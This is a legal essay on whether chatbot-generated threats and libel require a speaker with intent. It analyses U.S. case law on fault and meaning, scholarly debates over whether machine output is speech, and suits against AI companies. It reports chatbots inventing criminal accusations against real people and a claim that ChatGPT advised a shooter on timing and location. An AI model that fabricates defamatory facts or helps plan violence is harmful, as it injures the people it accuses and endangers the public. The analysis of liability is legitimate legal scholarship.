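# Whether Machine-Generated Threats and Defamation Need a Speaker with Intent

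## What do threat law and libel law ask about words and minds?

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most speech from punishment, but courts exclude a few categories, including true threats and defamation. A true threat is a statement that conveys a serious intention to commit unlawful violence. Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to someone else, that harms the person's reputation; libel is the written form. Generative models, the software behind chatbots, can produce both. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her neighbour, Martin Keller, and it replies, "Martin Keller has a conviction for fraud," when he has none. Or suppose a chatbot with access to an email account sends Ruth Amin the message "I will hurt you." If a person had written these sentences, a court would consider that person's state of mind, but a chatbot may not have one. Prosecutors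 can punish a threat only if the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take it, and a defamation plaintiff normally has to prove some fault.

### The meaning of the words and the fault of the defendant

Courts in both threat and libel law treat meaning and fault as separate questions. Under the meaning test, a court decides what a reasonable reader or recipient would understand the words to mean, regardless of what the speaker had in mind. Fault is the state of mind, or the lack of care, that the law requires of a defendant before a court may punish them or award damages.

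The threat cases make this distinction explicitly. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the leading modern decision on threats, the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that the existence of a threat depends on "what the statement conveys" to the recipient, not on "the mental state of the author." The word "true" in "true threat" excludes jokes and exaggeration, such as telling a late friend "I am going to kill you for showing up late." On this view, a court could find that the message in Amin's inbox reads as a threat before considering the defendant's state of mind.

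Lawyers cause confusion by using "intent" for at least three different things in threat law. It can mean the intention that the words express, which is that somebody means to do violence, the speaker's wish that the recipient feel threatened, or the speaker's plan, if any, to carry out the threat. Prosecutors do not have to prove such a plan, even under the stricter rule that Justice Sonia Sotomayor proposed in her separate opinion in the case. The definition of a true threat uses "intention" in the first sense, so the word does not by itself rule out a true threat produced by a mindless program.

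That conclusion might still be right for some other reason. Sotomayor opposed the separation, arguing that a mental element belongs inside the category of true threats. She relied on *Virginia v. Black*, a 2003 decision about cross burning, and on what she called a commonsense understanding that "threatening someone is an intentional act." The majority, whose view is the law, answered that the statute in *Black* already required intent, so the earlier Court had not considered whether the First Amendment demands it.

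The Court requires the state to prove a culpable mind in order to protect lawful speech near the legal line from a chilling effect. People who are unsure where that line is, fear that a jury will misplace it, or cannot afford a lawsuit will keep quiet about things they have every right to say. The requirement gives them some margin, though the Court admitted that it also lets some real threats go unpunished because nobody can prove what the defendant was thinking. The requirement does not imply that words without a guilty author are harmless. In discussing incitement, the Court remarked that the harm can arise even when "a clueless speaker" has no idea what the words will do.

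### From purpose down to strict liability

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are, and the definitions are easiest to understand with a human sender. Suppose Neil, a former colleague of Amin's, emails her the same four words, "I will hurt you."

Neil acts with purpose if he wants Amin to take the email as a threat. He acts with knowledge if he isn't trying to frighten her (perhaps he is showing off to friends copied on the message) but is practically certain that she will take it that way. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose the line comes from a film they once watched together. Neil is reckless if it occurs to him that Amin may not recognise it and he sends the email anyway. He is only negligent if the possibility never occurs to him but would have occurred to any reasonable person. Strict liability requires no proof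 of fault. Neil would be liable even if he had named the film in the subject line and a defect he could not have foreseen in his email program had dropped the subject line.

The important divide in this ladder is between recklessness and negligence. Recklessness and the levels above it are subjective standards, so the prosecutor has to prove something about what Neil actually wanted, knew or suspected. Negligence is an objective standard, which compares Neil with a reasonable person, whatever he actually thought. In *Counterman* the U.S. Supreme Court set the constitutional minimum for threats at recklessness, so Neil cannot be convicted if he was merely negligent. The Court has required intent, a higher standard, for incitement to lawbreaking because incitement is so close to political protest.

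All of this assumes that Neil knows what his email contains. Everyone in *Counterman* agreed that a person who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that it holds a threatening letter is not liable. This will matter for companies, which do not read most of what their chatbots write.

Suppose Neil tells everyone on the street that Martin Keller has a conviction for fraud. The same levels of fault apply, but in defamation they mainly concern whether the words are true, rather than how other people will take them, as with threats. Neil might have invented the story to spread a lie (purpose), or passed on a story he knew to be false because it amused him (knowledge). He might have heard it from a man with a grudge, doubted it, and repeated it (recklessness). He might have believed it without looking at court records that a careful person would have checked (negligence). Or he might have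 checked them and found Keller's name there because of a clerk's mistake, in which case he would be liable only under a rule of strict liability.

### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is mostly state law, and the lists of its elements differ. A recent pair comes from a case about machine output. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware decision on an activist's suit over false accusations by Google's AI products, set out the rules of two states. In Delaware the plaintiff must allege:

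1. a statement of defamatory character;
2. publication of it to a third party;
3. reference to the plaintiff;
4. the third party's understanding that it is defamatory;
5. injury.

Keller's complaint would fit fairly easily. A fraud conviction is discreditable, the reply names him, and the neighbour who read it was a third party who would have understood its defamatory meaning. He would have to show injury, unless the statement belongs to one of the categories for which Delaware does not require proof of specific losses. If Keller had typed the question himself and shown nobody the answer, there would be no publication and therefore no defamation. Threats differ because a message that only Amin reads can be a complete threat.

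The Delaware list does not include fault. Tennessee's version, which Google wanted the court to apply, requires that the defendant published the statement knowing that it was false and defamatory, with reckless disregard for its truth, or with negligence in failing to find out whether it was true. Adams added that in either state the federal Constitution requires more when the plaintiff is a public figure. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that a chatbot's text can be defamatory, and the judge took no position on that question.

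U.S. constitutional limits on libel law date from the 1960s. Under the older common law, a publisher was strictly liable for a false and damaging statement, and the Alabama rule at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) was similar. In March 1960 the newspaper had run an advertisement raising money for the defence of Martin Luther King Jr. and for student protesters. Among its errors, the advertisement said that police had "ringed" a college campus in Montgomery and arrested King seven times, when they had only deployed near the campus and had arrested him four times. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued and won $500,000. Alabama law let the jury presume his losses, and the newspaper's only defence on the facts was to prove them true in every particular. Honest belief could at most reduce punitive damages. The award was a thousand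 times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel statute, and a conviction under that statute would have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Court reversed the judgment. It held that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proving "actual malice" with "convincing clarity". Actual malice means knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The Court found Sullivan's evidence insufficient on both fault and meaning, and either failure would have defeated his claim. On fault, no one had checked the advertisement against stories in the newspaper's own files that contradicted it, but the Court considered this negligence at most. The stories in the files did not prove that the *Times* "knew" the advertisement was false, because the guilty state of mind had to belong to the people in the organisation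 who were responsible for publishing it. On meaning, the advertisement never mentioned Sullivan, and his witnesses had connected it with him only because he ran the police.

The U.S. Supreme Court defined "reckless disregard" in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read on television a union member's sworn claim that money had passed between the union's local president and a deputy sheriff, Thompson. The claim was false. The state's highest court found St. Amant reckless because he had no personal knowledge of the matter, had not checked with others at the union office, and gave no thought to what the broadcast would do to Thompson. The Supreme Court reversed. The majority held that the evidence must allow the conclusion that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement, regardless of what a prudent publisher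 would have done.

One objection is that this rewards people for not checking. The Court conceded that its rule would leave some plaintiffs without a remedy that a reasonable-care standard would give them, but accepted this for the sake of public debate. It added that a defendant who swears he acted in good faith is unlikely to persuade a jury if he made the story up, took it from an unverified anonymous phone call, or had obvious reasons to distrust his informant. Jurors can infer from such circumstances that the defendant doubted the story, but they must still find that he did. Justice Abe Fortas, dissenting, would have imposed a duty to check before accusing someone of a crime, which seems closer to what most people would expect of a careful speaker.

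Keller is not a public official, so his position depends on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). In that case, a magazine that carried the views of the right-wing John Birch Society had defamed Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, over his work for a private client. The Court had already extended the actual malice requirement to public figures, meaning people of general fame and those who step into a particular public controversy. Gertz was neither, and none of the prospective jurors at his trial had heard of him. The Court reasoned that private people have fewer means of answering a lie in public and have not volunteered for the exposure. It therefore let each state choose its own standard for private plaintiffs "so long as they do not impose liability without fault". States have commonly chosen negligence. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained in dissent that he did not know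 the parameters of negligence "as applied to the news media", and they are even less clear for chatbots.

*Gertz* also ties damages to the degree of fault. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental suffering as well as financial loss. Presumed and punitive damages require proof that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A chatbot company's lawyers will notice two limits on the holding. The Court was writing about publishers and broadcasters, and it left open the case of a false statement whose content gives no warning that it could damage anyone. A sentence about a fraud conviction does give that warning, but only to someone who reads it. Justice Byron White, dissenting, would have kept strict liability because nobody had forced the publisher to circulate the falsehood.

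Under these rules, the plaintiff never has to show that the defendant meant to harm anyone's reputation. Despite its name, "actual malice" has nothing to do with ill will. A reporter who knowingly prints an invented scandal about a senator acts with actual malice even if he admires the senator, while a reporter who sincerely believes the false story he prints does not, even if he loathes the senator. In *St. Amant*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the candidate's heedlessness of the consequences for Thompson "colorless" as evidence because it did not show whether he doubted the story. Keller would have to prove even less, in most places only a failure to take reasonable care. So even if a model cannot intend to defame, it does not follow that nobody can be liable for what it writes.

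Libel law requires that somebody be at fault, which is a real difficulty when a machine generates the statement. Browning (2026), a retired Texas judge, surveys suits including *Walters v. OpenAI* in *Libel by Chatbot?* and asks whether a liability regime that "presupposes a real, human speaker with a real, human state of mind" still fits. This worry is stronger for actual malice, because a court must find that someone knew the statement was false or doubted its truth. It is weaker for negligence, because the court judges conduct by an external standard and needs only a person or company that should have taken more care.

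The actual-malice rule also looks unlikely to disappear soon. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear law professor Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN, which could have let it revisit *Sullivan*. Justice Thomas (2026), in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.*, dissented with Justice Neil Gorsuch and described actual malice as an "exacting standard" that the Court itself created. Quinn reports in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*, for CBS News, that no other justice has shown interest in reconsidering the standard.

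The table compares threat law and libel law in their usual forms. Criminal libel laws also exist, and the Court has applied the actual-malice rule to them too.

| | Meaning test | Minimum fault | Standard of proof | Who sues or prosecutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats** | Would a reasonable recipient take the words as a serious expression of intent to commit violence? | Recklessness about the threatening character of the words | Beyond a reasonable doubt | A state or federal prosecutor |
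| **Defamation** | Would a reasonable reader take the words as a damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff? | Public officials and public figures: actual malice. Private people: some fault, commonly negligence | Actual malice: clear and convincing evidence. Negligence: usually more likely than not | The person whom the statement concerns |

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The company that trains it, the developer, first trains it on an enormous quantity of writing until it predicts well what comes next. Given a prompt, the model then calculates which words are likely to follow, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that the result is usually new text and not a copy. The predictions tend to be accurate about Richard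 Nixon, whose misdeeds are widely covered in the training data, but about less famous people they can be a statistical best guess. An early version of ChatGPT, for example, falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor who has written about trade secrets, had been found liable for misappropriating them. A false statement produced as though it were fact is called a hallucination. It reads just like a true one and sometimes includes invented quotations from real newspapers. After this initial training, developers train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests or to say that it does not know. The deployer, the company that offers the model in a product, typically adds system instructions, a standing text that the model receives along with whatever the user types. Either company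 may also install an output filter, software that checks the text before the user sees it and can block or change it. People make choices at every stage, but ordinarily none of them has read "Martin Keller has a conviction for fraud" when it appears on the neighbour's screen.

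## Can text without an author's intention threaten or defame?

Since no employee had read the sentence about Martin Keller and the neighbour had only asked a question, some legal scholars would conclude that nobody said it. If they are right, a court would never consider whether anyone was at fault, because Keller would have no statement to complain about.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

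Dan Burk, a law professor, makes this case in *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024). Asemic writing looks like writing but carries no meaning. James Grimmelmann, who teaches internet law at Cornell, calls Burk's article "the most pungent argument" that AI output is not meaningful enough to defame anyone. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, quote Burk at length and build a First Amendment argument on similar premises. Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

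1. Words are speech only if someone uses them with communicative intent, meaning that the person is trying to convey something by them.
2. The model has no such intent. It calculates likely next words and has no awareness or beliefs.
3. The user has none either. Her prompt causes the text, but she does not choose the wording and mostly cannot foresee it.
4. Nor does the developer. Its staff may know that the model tends to produce damaging falsehoods, but they do not know about this one.
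5. Nobody else is left, so the text has no speaker and is not speech.

Atkinson and colleagues defend the opening premise mostly by example. A garment factory can throw away scraps of black cloth without destroying any speech, although the Supreme Court in 1969 protected students who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War. If someone accidentally spills paint on a sheet of paper, a police officer can throw the paper away, whereas a painted portrait is expression. The materials are the same, but a person meant something by the armband and the portrait. On this view, models cannot mean anything because intention requires sentience and self-awareness.

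The article also requires the speaker to be human, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument. It describes gorillas that use sign language as sentient, self-aware and able to communicate deliberately, yet they have no free speech rights. So intention is not sufficient, and it is unclear what would change if a machine had it. According to the main text, a machine with real intentions might one day produce protected speech, but a footnote restricts the First Amendment to humans regardless. The article also lists things models cannot do, such as making significant innovations, and this list is now dated. The legal argument does not depend on the list, because it rests on intention.

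Burk writes that the machine is not a speaker "for tort, First Amendment, or related purposes", which would defeat both Keller's libel claim and any constitutional defence to it. Atkinson and colleagues argue only that the Constitution does not protect the output. Their argument does not affect Keller's claim, since a court could deny a text constitutional protection and still find that it damaged his reputation. People on both sides conflate these two claims because "speech" is the ordinary word for both.

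The argument is also narrower than it seems, because it covers only text that nobody dictated or adopted, such as the sentence about Keller. If Neil asks a chatbot for a menacing email, reads the draft and sends it to Ruth Amin, he has communicated something, and Atkinson and colleagues agree that using a model's output is an intentional act by the user. They also accept that output may be speech when a developer directs a model to produce a particular message.

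### Can words mean something with no mind behind them?

Burk writes that, with no author to supply the meaning of chatbot text, "all the meaning in the text must be supplied by the reader." His description suggests the plainest legal reply, because courts already look to the reader for meaning. Delaware libel plaintiffs must show how a third party understood the statement, and the majority in *Counterman* treated the existence of a threat as depending on what the words convey. A judge applying the meaning test to Keller's case would ask what the neighbour reasonably understood the sentence to mean, and she understood it to mean that he is a convicted fraudster.

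Burk's defenders could answer that readers are normally trying to work out what somebody is telling them. A hiker who finds driftwood that spells "KELLER STOLE" has not received an accusation. That seems right, but the meaning test gives the same result, because a reasonable hiker would put the letters down to chance. The objection then depends on whether people treat chatbot answers like the driftwood, which evidence can settle. The meaning test also deals with a puzzle raised by Atkinson and colleagues, who ask when constitutional protection would begin as a model's output progresses from the gibberish of early training to fluent English. For libel, the text starts to matter when a reader can make out an accusation in it.

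The legal theorist Lawrence Solum addressed the deeper question well before chatbots worked well. *Artificial Meaning* (Solum 2014) begins by separating several senses of "meaning". In "I know what the letter means", the word refers to the content that a translator would carry over, while in "I didn't mean to hurt your feelings" it refers to a purpose. Solum is interested in content, and starts from a simplified version of Paul Grice's theory of how speakers convey it. Suppose a driver flashes her headlights at you one night. You work out that she wants you to realise your own lights are off, and you realise it because you recognise what she wants. On Grice's account, what a speaker means is the effect she intends to produce in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention.

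Solum then describes a case that the account does not fit. An AI system runs a complicated traffic intersection in Shanghai. It changes speed limits and lanes from moment to moment, enacts new traffic rules, invents symbols for new offences and makes videos to explain them. Solum stipulates that the system has no mental states, yet drivers and pedestrians understand its signs and act on them. Barbara Levenbook, reviewing the essay for Jotwell in 2014, points out that anyone who finds the story coherent has to give up either the claim that marks mean nothing unless someone intends them to, or the claim that intentions are mental states.

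In a second version, the technology collapses and teams of people take over. They draft different parts of the traffic code, and often no single person has read a whole regulation before it takes effect. Solum infers that the meaning of most legal texts is just as artificial. Levenbook finds this part weaker because careful defenders of legislative intention never claimed that one person held it. The intersection story is more useful for Keller's purposes, but it differs from his case because drivers obey the signs partly because people in a public authority chose to set up the system. A chatbot company also sets up its system to answer questions, but it gives the answers no official standing.

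In a more recent defence that needs no thought experiment, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary English meaning, and is true, whether or not the chatbot means anything by it. Social conventions give sentences their meaning, and even people sometimes use words that don't match what they had in mind. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays, and it praised lines she had never written. Calling those lines fabricated only makes sense if the text meant that they were in her essay. The same goes for hallucination in general, because meaningless text cannot be false.

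The philosophical case on the other side now rests on assertion rather than meaning. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that people share knowledge through assertion cooperatively, which requires giving proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation. This is a form of respect that the recipient owes in return. On this view, we owe no such respect to present-day language models, so they cannot be showing it to us and therefore cannot make assertions. They may inform us only as a reliable clock does. Defenders of machine assertion point to airport loudspeakers, where passengers learn about a gate change in the same way whether a computer or an employee announces it.

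Even if Almotahari is right that assertion involves cooperating with listeners and showing them respect, the lack of that attitude can hardly put a text beyond the reach of libel law. Libel requires a statement of fact, and someone might take "statement" to mean an assertion in this demanding sense. But the standard libel defendant is a man who spreads an invented scandal, and he neither cooperates with his listeners nor shows them respect. Almotahari would treat his lie as a defective case of assertion, and libel law has always covered such cases.

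Judges do not have to settle any of this. In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann (2024) distinguishes whether an AI system can produce meaning from whether it can have knowledge, and argues that lawyers need not accept the philosophers' answer to either question. Courts already treat corporations as persons, and "if corporations can be human enough to commit defamation, so can computers." Atkinson and colleagues reply that corporations consist of people and act through them. That reply has some force against the claim that machines can have knowledge, because in *Sullivan* the guilty state of mind had to belong to people at the newspaper. It has much less force against the claim that their output can have meaning, because the neighbour can understand the accusation against Keller even if the model knows nothing. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume this difference between meaning and knowledge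 when they propose treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions.

### A misprint, a parrot and a form letter

Three cases without AI help test these positions. Suppose a local newspaper means to print "Martin Keller has no conviction for fraud", but the word "no" drops out. Nobody intended the printed sentence, yet readers will believe that he has a conviction. Keller would have to show that somebody was careless, but that is a question of fault, and nobody would doubt what the sentence means. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh quotes in Reason, similarly counts communication "intentionally or by a negligent act" as publication.

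Burk's side can fairly reply that the editor was trying to tell readers something about Keller, though not the message that was printed. The misprint therefore shows that a text can defame without anyone intending the defamatory meaning, but it does not prove that a text can defame when nobody was trying to say anything.

Atkinson and colleagues compare models to parrots and remark that nobody has claimed a First Amendment right to listen to one. If a parrot in a bar squawks "Martin Keller is a thief," customers laugh because they know that parrots repeat sounds. A customer who takes it seriously probably suspects that the parrot's owner says it at home, and so believes the owner. The parrot therefore does not defame Keller, but a court could reach that result by asking how the customers understood the words, without any theory of the parrot's intentions.

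If the parrot instead answered questions about everyone on the street and was usually right, people would start to consult it. Keller would then lose friends and perhaps his job over a wrong answer about him, whatever was going on in the bird's head. A chatbot is more like this second parrot than the first. An owner who kept putting the parrot on the bar after hearing about the mistake would also seem more at fault than one who didn't know about it.

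A company is plainly involved in the case of the form letter. A bank's software writes to Keller's employer that he has defaulted on a loan, because a clerk credited his payment to the wrong account. No employee composed or read the letter, but the employer will still take it as the bank's statement, and it is hard to imagine a judge accepting the defence that nobody made it. An employee did write the template and meant it to accuse whoever's name the software filled in, whereas no developer writes a template for fraud convictions. That makes it harder to attribute the sentence about Keller to the developer's company, but the sentence still has meaning. The difference is also one of degree, since both companies built a system to send out information about people in wording that no one would check.

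A threat must also convey that somebody intends violence. A message that everyone knows to be random output may not convey that. Amin, however, received "I will hurt you" from a person's email account, and she would reasonably suppose that the person sent it.

### What a developer would lose if output were not speech

Burk's argument would defeat Keller's claim at the outset, but it would also remove constitutional protections that developers might need in other cases. The Supreme Court imposed the fault requirements of *Sullivan* and *Gertz* because libel judgments can burden speech. If chatbot output is not speech, that reason no longer applies, and a state could make developers strictly liable for every false accusation, much as Alabama did with newspapers before 1964. Atkinson and colleagues seem to accept this, suggesting that a technology as consequential as fire or electricity might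 call for strict liability in some cases. The recklessness minimum for threats also comes from the First Amendment, so if the output is not speech, a prosecutor would have to prove only the state of mind that the statute and ordinary criminal law require.

The outcome depends on separate rulings on whether the text is a statement under libel law and whether it is speech under the First Amendment.

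| How a court classifies the text | Keller's libel claim | The developer's constitutional protection |
|---|---|---|
| A statement, and speech | He can sue | He must prove at least the fault that the Constitution requires |
| A statement, but not speech | He can sue | None from the fault rules; the state could choose strict liability |
| Not a statement, but speech | It fails | The developer could raise the First Amendment against other claims, such as product liability |
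| Neither | It fails | None from the First Amendment against those other claims |

Burk's position leads to the bottom row. Atkinson and colleagues' argument is compatible with "a statement, but not speech", which is the worst outcome for a developer. That combination is a little strange because Keller's injury comes entirely from what readers understood the words to say. A state that punishes the words is therefore regulating a message, even if no person composed it. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* makes a similar point about a suit over a teenager's suicide, in which the plaintiff blamed faulty product design but the alleged harm came from "what the chatbot said."

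Newspapers fall roughly in the top row. American courts regularly award libel judgments, which impose liability for speech. This answers the worry of legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, quoted by Atkinson and colleagues, that treating output as speech would probably prevent liability for harmful output. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), by Spence Purnell, calls model output speech because human decisions shape it at every stage, but still leaves room for some suits over accusations invented by a model.

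If a company claims its model's output as its own speech, it is also the speaker when the output defames someone, which it may not want. Atkinson and colleagues observe that no large developer has claimed its model's words as its own, and that Google tells users in its guidance for Gemini in its office software that the suggestions do not represent Google's views.

### The rights of the people who read it

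One can claim protection for AI output without claiming that it has an author, by appealing to the rights of its audience. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights. They argue that the output may still deserve protection because of its creators' rights and, probably more importantly, the rights of users, who learn from it and use it in their own writing. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) likewise puts the right to information first and says that critics make too much of the missing human speaker.

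The disagreement is over whether a listener's right depends on a speaker's. Atkinson and colleagues say that it does. They argue that a city can remove a rock from a park even if a visitor finds a profound message in its shape. They also argue that users have no right to the most convenient tool for writing or research, just as a sculptor has no right to carve marble with a machine gun. Salib (2024), a law professor at Houston, also denies that a model's output is protected speech of the model, its maker or its user.

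The tool comparison works well for a law that restricts chatbots for reasons unrelated to their messages, but badly for one that forbids them to criticise the governor. A government that passed the second kind of law would be trying to control what citizens read, which is no less troubling when the text has no human author. Atkinson and colleagues partly agree. They quote Lawrence Lessig's view that government should remain neutral between viewpoints even when machine speech has no protection, and they want courts to apply a stricter test than the most lenient one when a restriction affects what people later say. Their position is therefore closer in practice to their opponents' than their conclusion suggests.

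Readers' rights would probably also bring in the fault rules, given the Court's reason for those rules. Nobody has much interest in reading a false accusation against Keller, but a developer liable for every error might stop its model from answering questions about real people, and the neighbour would then lose true answers as well. The chilling effect on a publisher has always been partly a loss to its readers. Still, the argument could reach too far. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that a user's right to receive output should trigger constitutional scrutiny whether or not the machine is a speaker, but it concedes that the line keeping this from covering every product that emits words is fragile.

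### Garcia and the Florida State University suit

The first important test came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. After her teenage son's suicide, a mother brought negligence and product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to chatbots playing characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief opposing the motion. It argued that the chatbots' output lacks human intent and expressive purpose, and that the First Amendment question needed a factual record.

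In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that she found the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' "speech", but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this baffling, and suspects that defence lawyers would read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. Conway declined to decide the question in the company's favour, but she did not rule that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, though people sometimes cite her decision for that.

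The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) wanted an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) criticises the order for presuming that the output is not expressive and for overlooking some of the people whose rights are at stake. FIRE worried that early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades, and it would apply the First Amendment to chatbots as strongly as to the printing press. The parties have since settled, so *Garcia* leaves only one trial judge's provisional doubt, which does not bind other courts. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case in which a Georgia state judge seemed to treat chatbot output as speech.

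The question is now before another federal court in Florida, where the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. The gunman killed two people in April 2025. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused on the place and time of day that would offer the most potential victims, according to the Associated Press report *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

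Both Florida suits concern a chatbot's statements to its user, whereas Keller's complaint would concern statements about him. If the court accepts OpenAI's speech defence, the ruling may block or narrow the widow's claims. In a libel case, the same ruling would mainly give the developer the protection of the constitutional fault rules, and Keller could still win by proving the fault they require.

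## Whose state of mind counts when a model writes?

To win his libel suit, Keller must prove that someone was at fault for the sentence about a fraud conviction. That could be the model, the neighbour who typed the question, the deployer that offers the chatbot or the developer that trained the model. The choice among them can decide a case before a jury hears any evidence about what people knew.

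### The model and the person who prompts it

A court that looked for the model's own state of mind would have some evidence. The company may have kept a log of the conversation, and many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Suppose the log contained the line "no record of a conviction, but the user wants an answer" just before the accusation. That line would come close to proving actual malice if a reporter had written it in a notebook, but its value in a model's log is doubtful because the model produces its reasoning by the same word-by-word prediction as its answers. Researchers also study whether models represent truth and falsehood internally, but a court would still have to decide whether such a representation counts as knowledge.

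If the model has no state of mind, a plaintiff who must prove the speaker's actual malice always loses. If it has one, the plaintiff still has no one to collect damages from. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that American law treats an AI system as property. The system cannot be a defendant, just as a person bitten by a dog sues the owner and not the dog. Keller would therefore need a second rule that attributes the model's knowledge to a company. Employers are already liable for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, but in those cases the jury can first decide what a human employee knew.

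The evidence about users is more familiar, since it consists of what they typed and what they did with the result. If the neighbour asked whether Keller had ever been in trouble with the police, her prompt shows curiosity, and she has published nothing. If she then posts the answer to the street's group chat, she is a publisher herself, and a court would examine how carefully she checked it. Neil's request for a menacing email to Ruth Amin is evidence of what he wanted, and sending the draft is better evidence.

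If courts considered only the user's state of mind, they would hold liable people who deliberately use a model to harm others or carelessly repeat its mistakes. But Keller would have no one to sue when an innocent question produces a false accusation that damages his reputation with the one person who reads it.

### What a company knows

A court can infer a deployer's state of mind from its system instructions, its tests before launch and the complaints it has received. Suppose a firm sells landlords a chatbot for checking prospective tenants, and instructs it to always give a definite answer about criminal records. The firm's staff have good reason to expect false accusations against people like Keller. A shop that uses the same model to answer questions about shoe sizes has much less reason to expect them. But a deployer often cannot see how the developer trained the model, so a court that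 considered only the deployer's state of mind might miss the developer's choices that made the accusation likely.

A developer's employees may have measured how often the model invents crimes, argued about the results and released the model anyway. The developer's records of this would look like strong evidence of knowledge, but a public figure who sues has to connect that knowledge to particular people.

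In *Page v. Oath Inc.* (2022), the Delaware Supreme Court made clear that a public figure suing a publisher for defamation must allege actual malice by the individuals responsible for the publication. Carter Page, an energy consultant who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, sued the owner of Yahoo News and HuffPost over eleven articles about his alleged contacts with Russian officials. He conceded that he was a public figure for this purpose, so he had to show actual malice. He relied partly on the company's profit from clicks and its former chief executive's support for Hillary Clinton. The court upheld the dismissal because the main article was at least substantially true and Page had not alleged actual malice by the individuals responsible for publishing the others.

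The court wrote that when the defendant is an institution, the state of mind must be "brought home", in *Sullivan*'s phrase, to the people in it who were responsible for the publication. It also cited *Dongguk University v. Yale University*, a federal appeals decision that requires the plaintiff to identify the responsible individual and prove that he or she had actual malice. A plaintiff therefore cannot combine what one employee knew with what another published. The responsible person need not be the writer, since an editor who approves a story she knows to be false would also fit the rule.

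With a chatbot, it is hard to say who acts as editor. The answer does not exist until the user asks for it, may never appear again in the same words, and usually reaches the screen within seconds. To approve the sentence about Keller, an employee would have to follow the neighbour's conversation and hold each reply for review, and the company would need someone to do the same for every other user. An output filter can check the text first, but a filter is also software, so it raises the same question about state of mind as the model.

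The people who approved the launch are perhaps the best candidates for the required state of mind. They may know that the model will make some false accusations but not know of any particular one. Under *St. Amant*, a defendant must have had serious doubts about the truth of the publication, which is difficult if they have never seen the sentence at issue. Accurate court records in the training data would not be enough to prove such doubts, just as accurate stories in the newspaper's files were not enough in *Sullivan*.

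A senator falsely accused by a chatbot could argue that releasing such a model is like publishing a thousand stories while knowing that ten are invented. A human publisher who did that would surely be reckless about all thousand. The analogy is somewhat persuasive if the developer measured a high error rate for accusations of crime, and much less so if errors are rare. A complaint about a particular falsehood makes the senator's case easier to prove because an employee then knows about it. Starbuck's suit against Google relies partly on this argument.

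The "brought home" rule could also reward ignorance. A newspaper that replaced its reporters with a model and told its editors not to read the copy might be safer from defamation suits by public figures than one that employed careful people. Courts can partly address this problem. *Page* notes that purposeful avoidance of the truth can indicate actual malice, so a policy adopted to keep editors ignorant might itself be evidence of malice. That reasoning would not apply to a company that skips human review because review would make the product useless.

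Keller is better placed than the senator, because a jury can find a company negligent without identifying an employee who doubted anything.

### Risky agents without intentions

Some scholars would extend something like Keller's position to everyone. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the worry that rules based on intention could immunise people who use AI, since the program has no intentions to find. They suggest thinking of programs as agents that act on behalf of human beings and create risks for others. The responsible parties are always the people and companies behind the program, and the law can reach them in three ways:

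- A principal answers for what an agent does on the principal's behalf, as an employer does for an employee.
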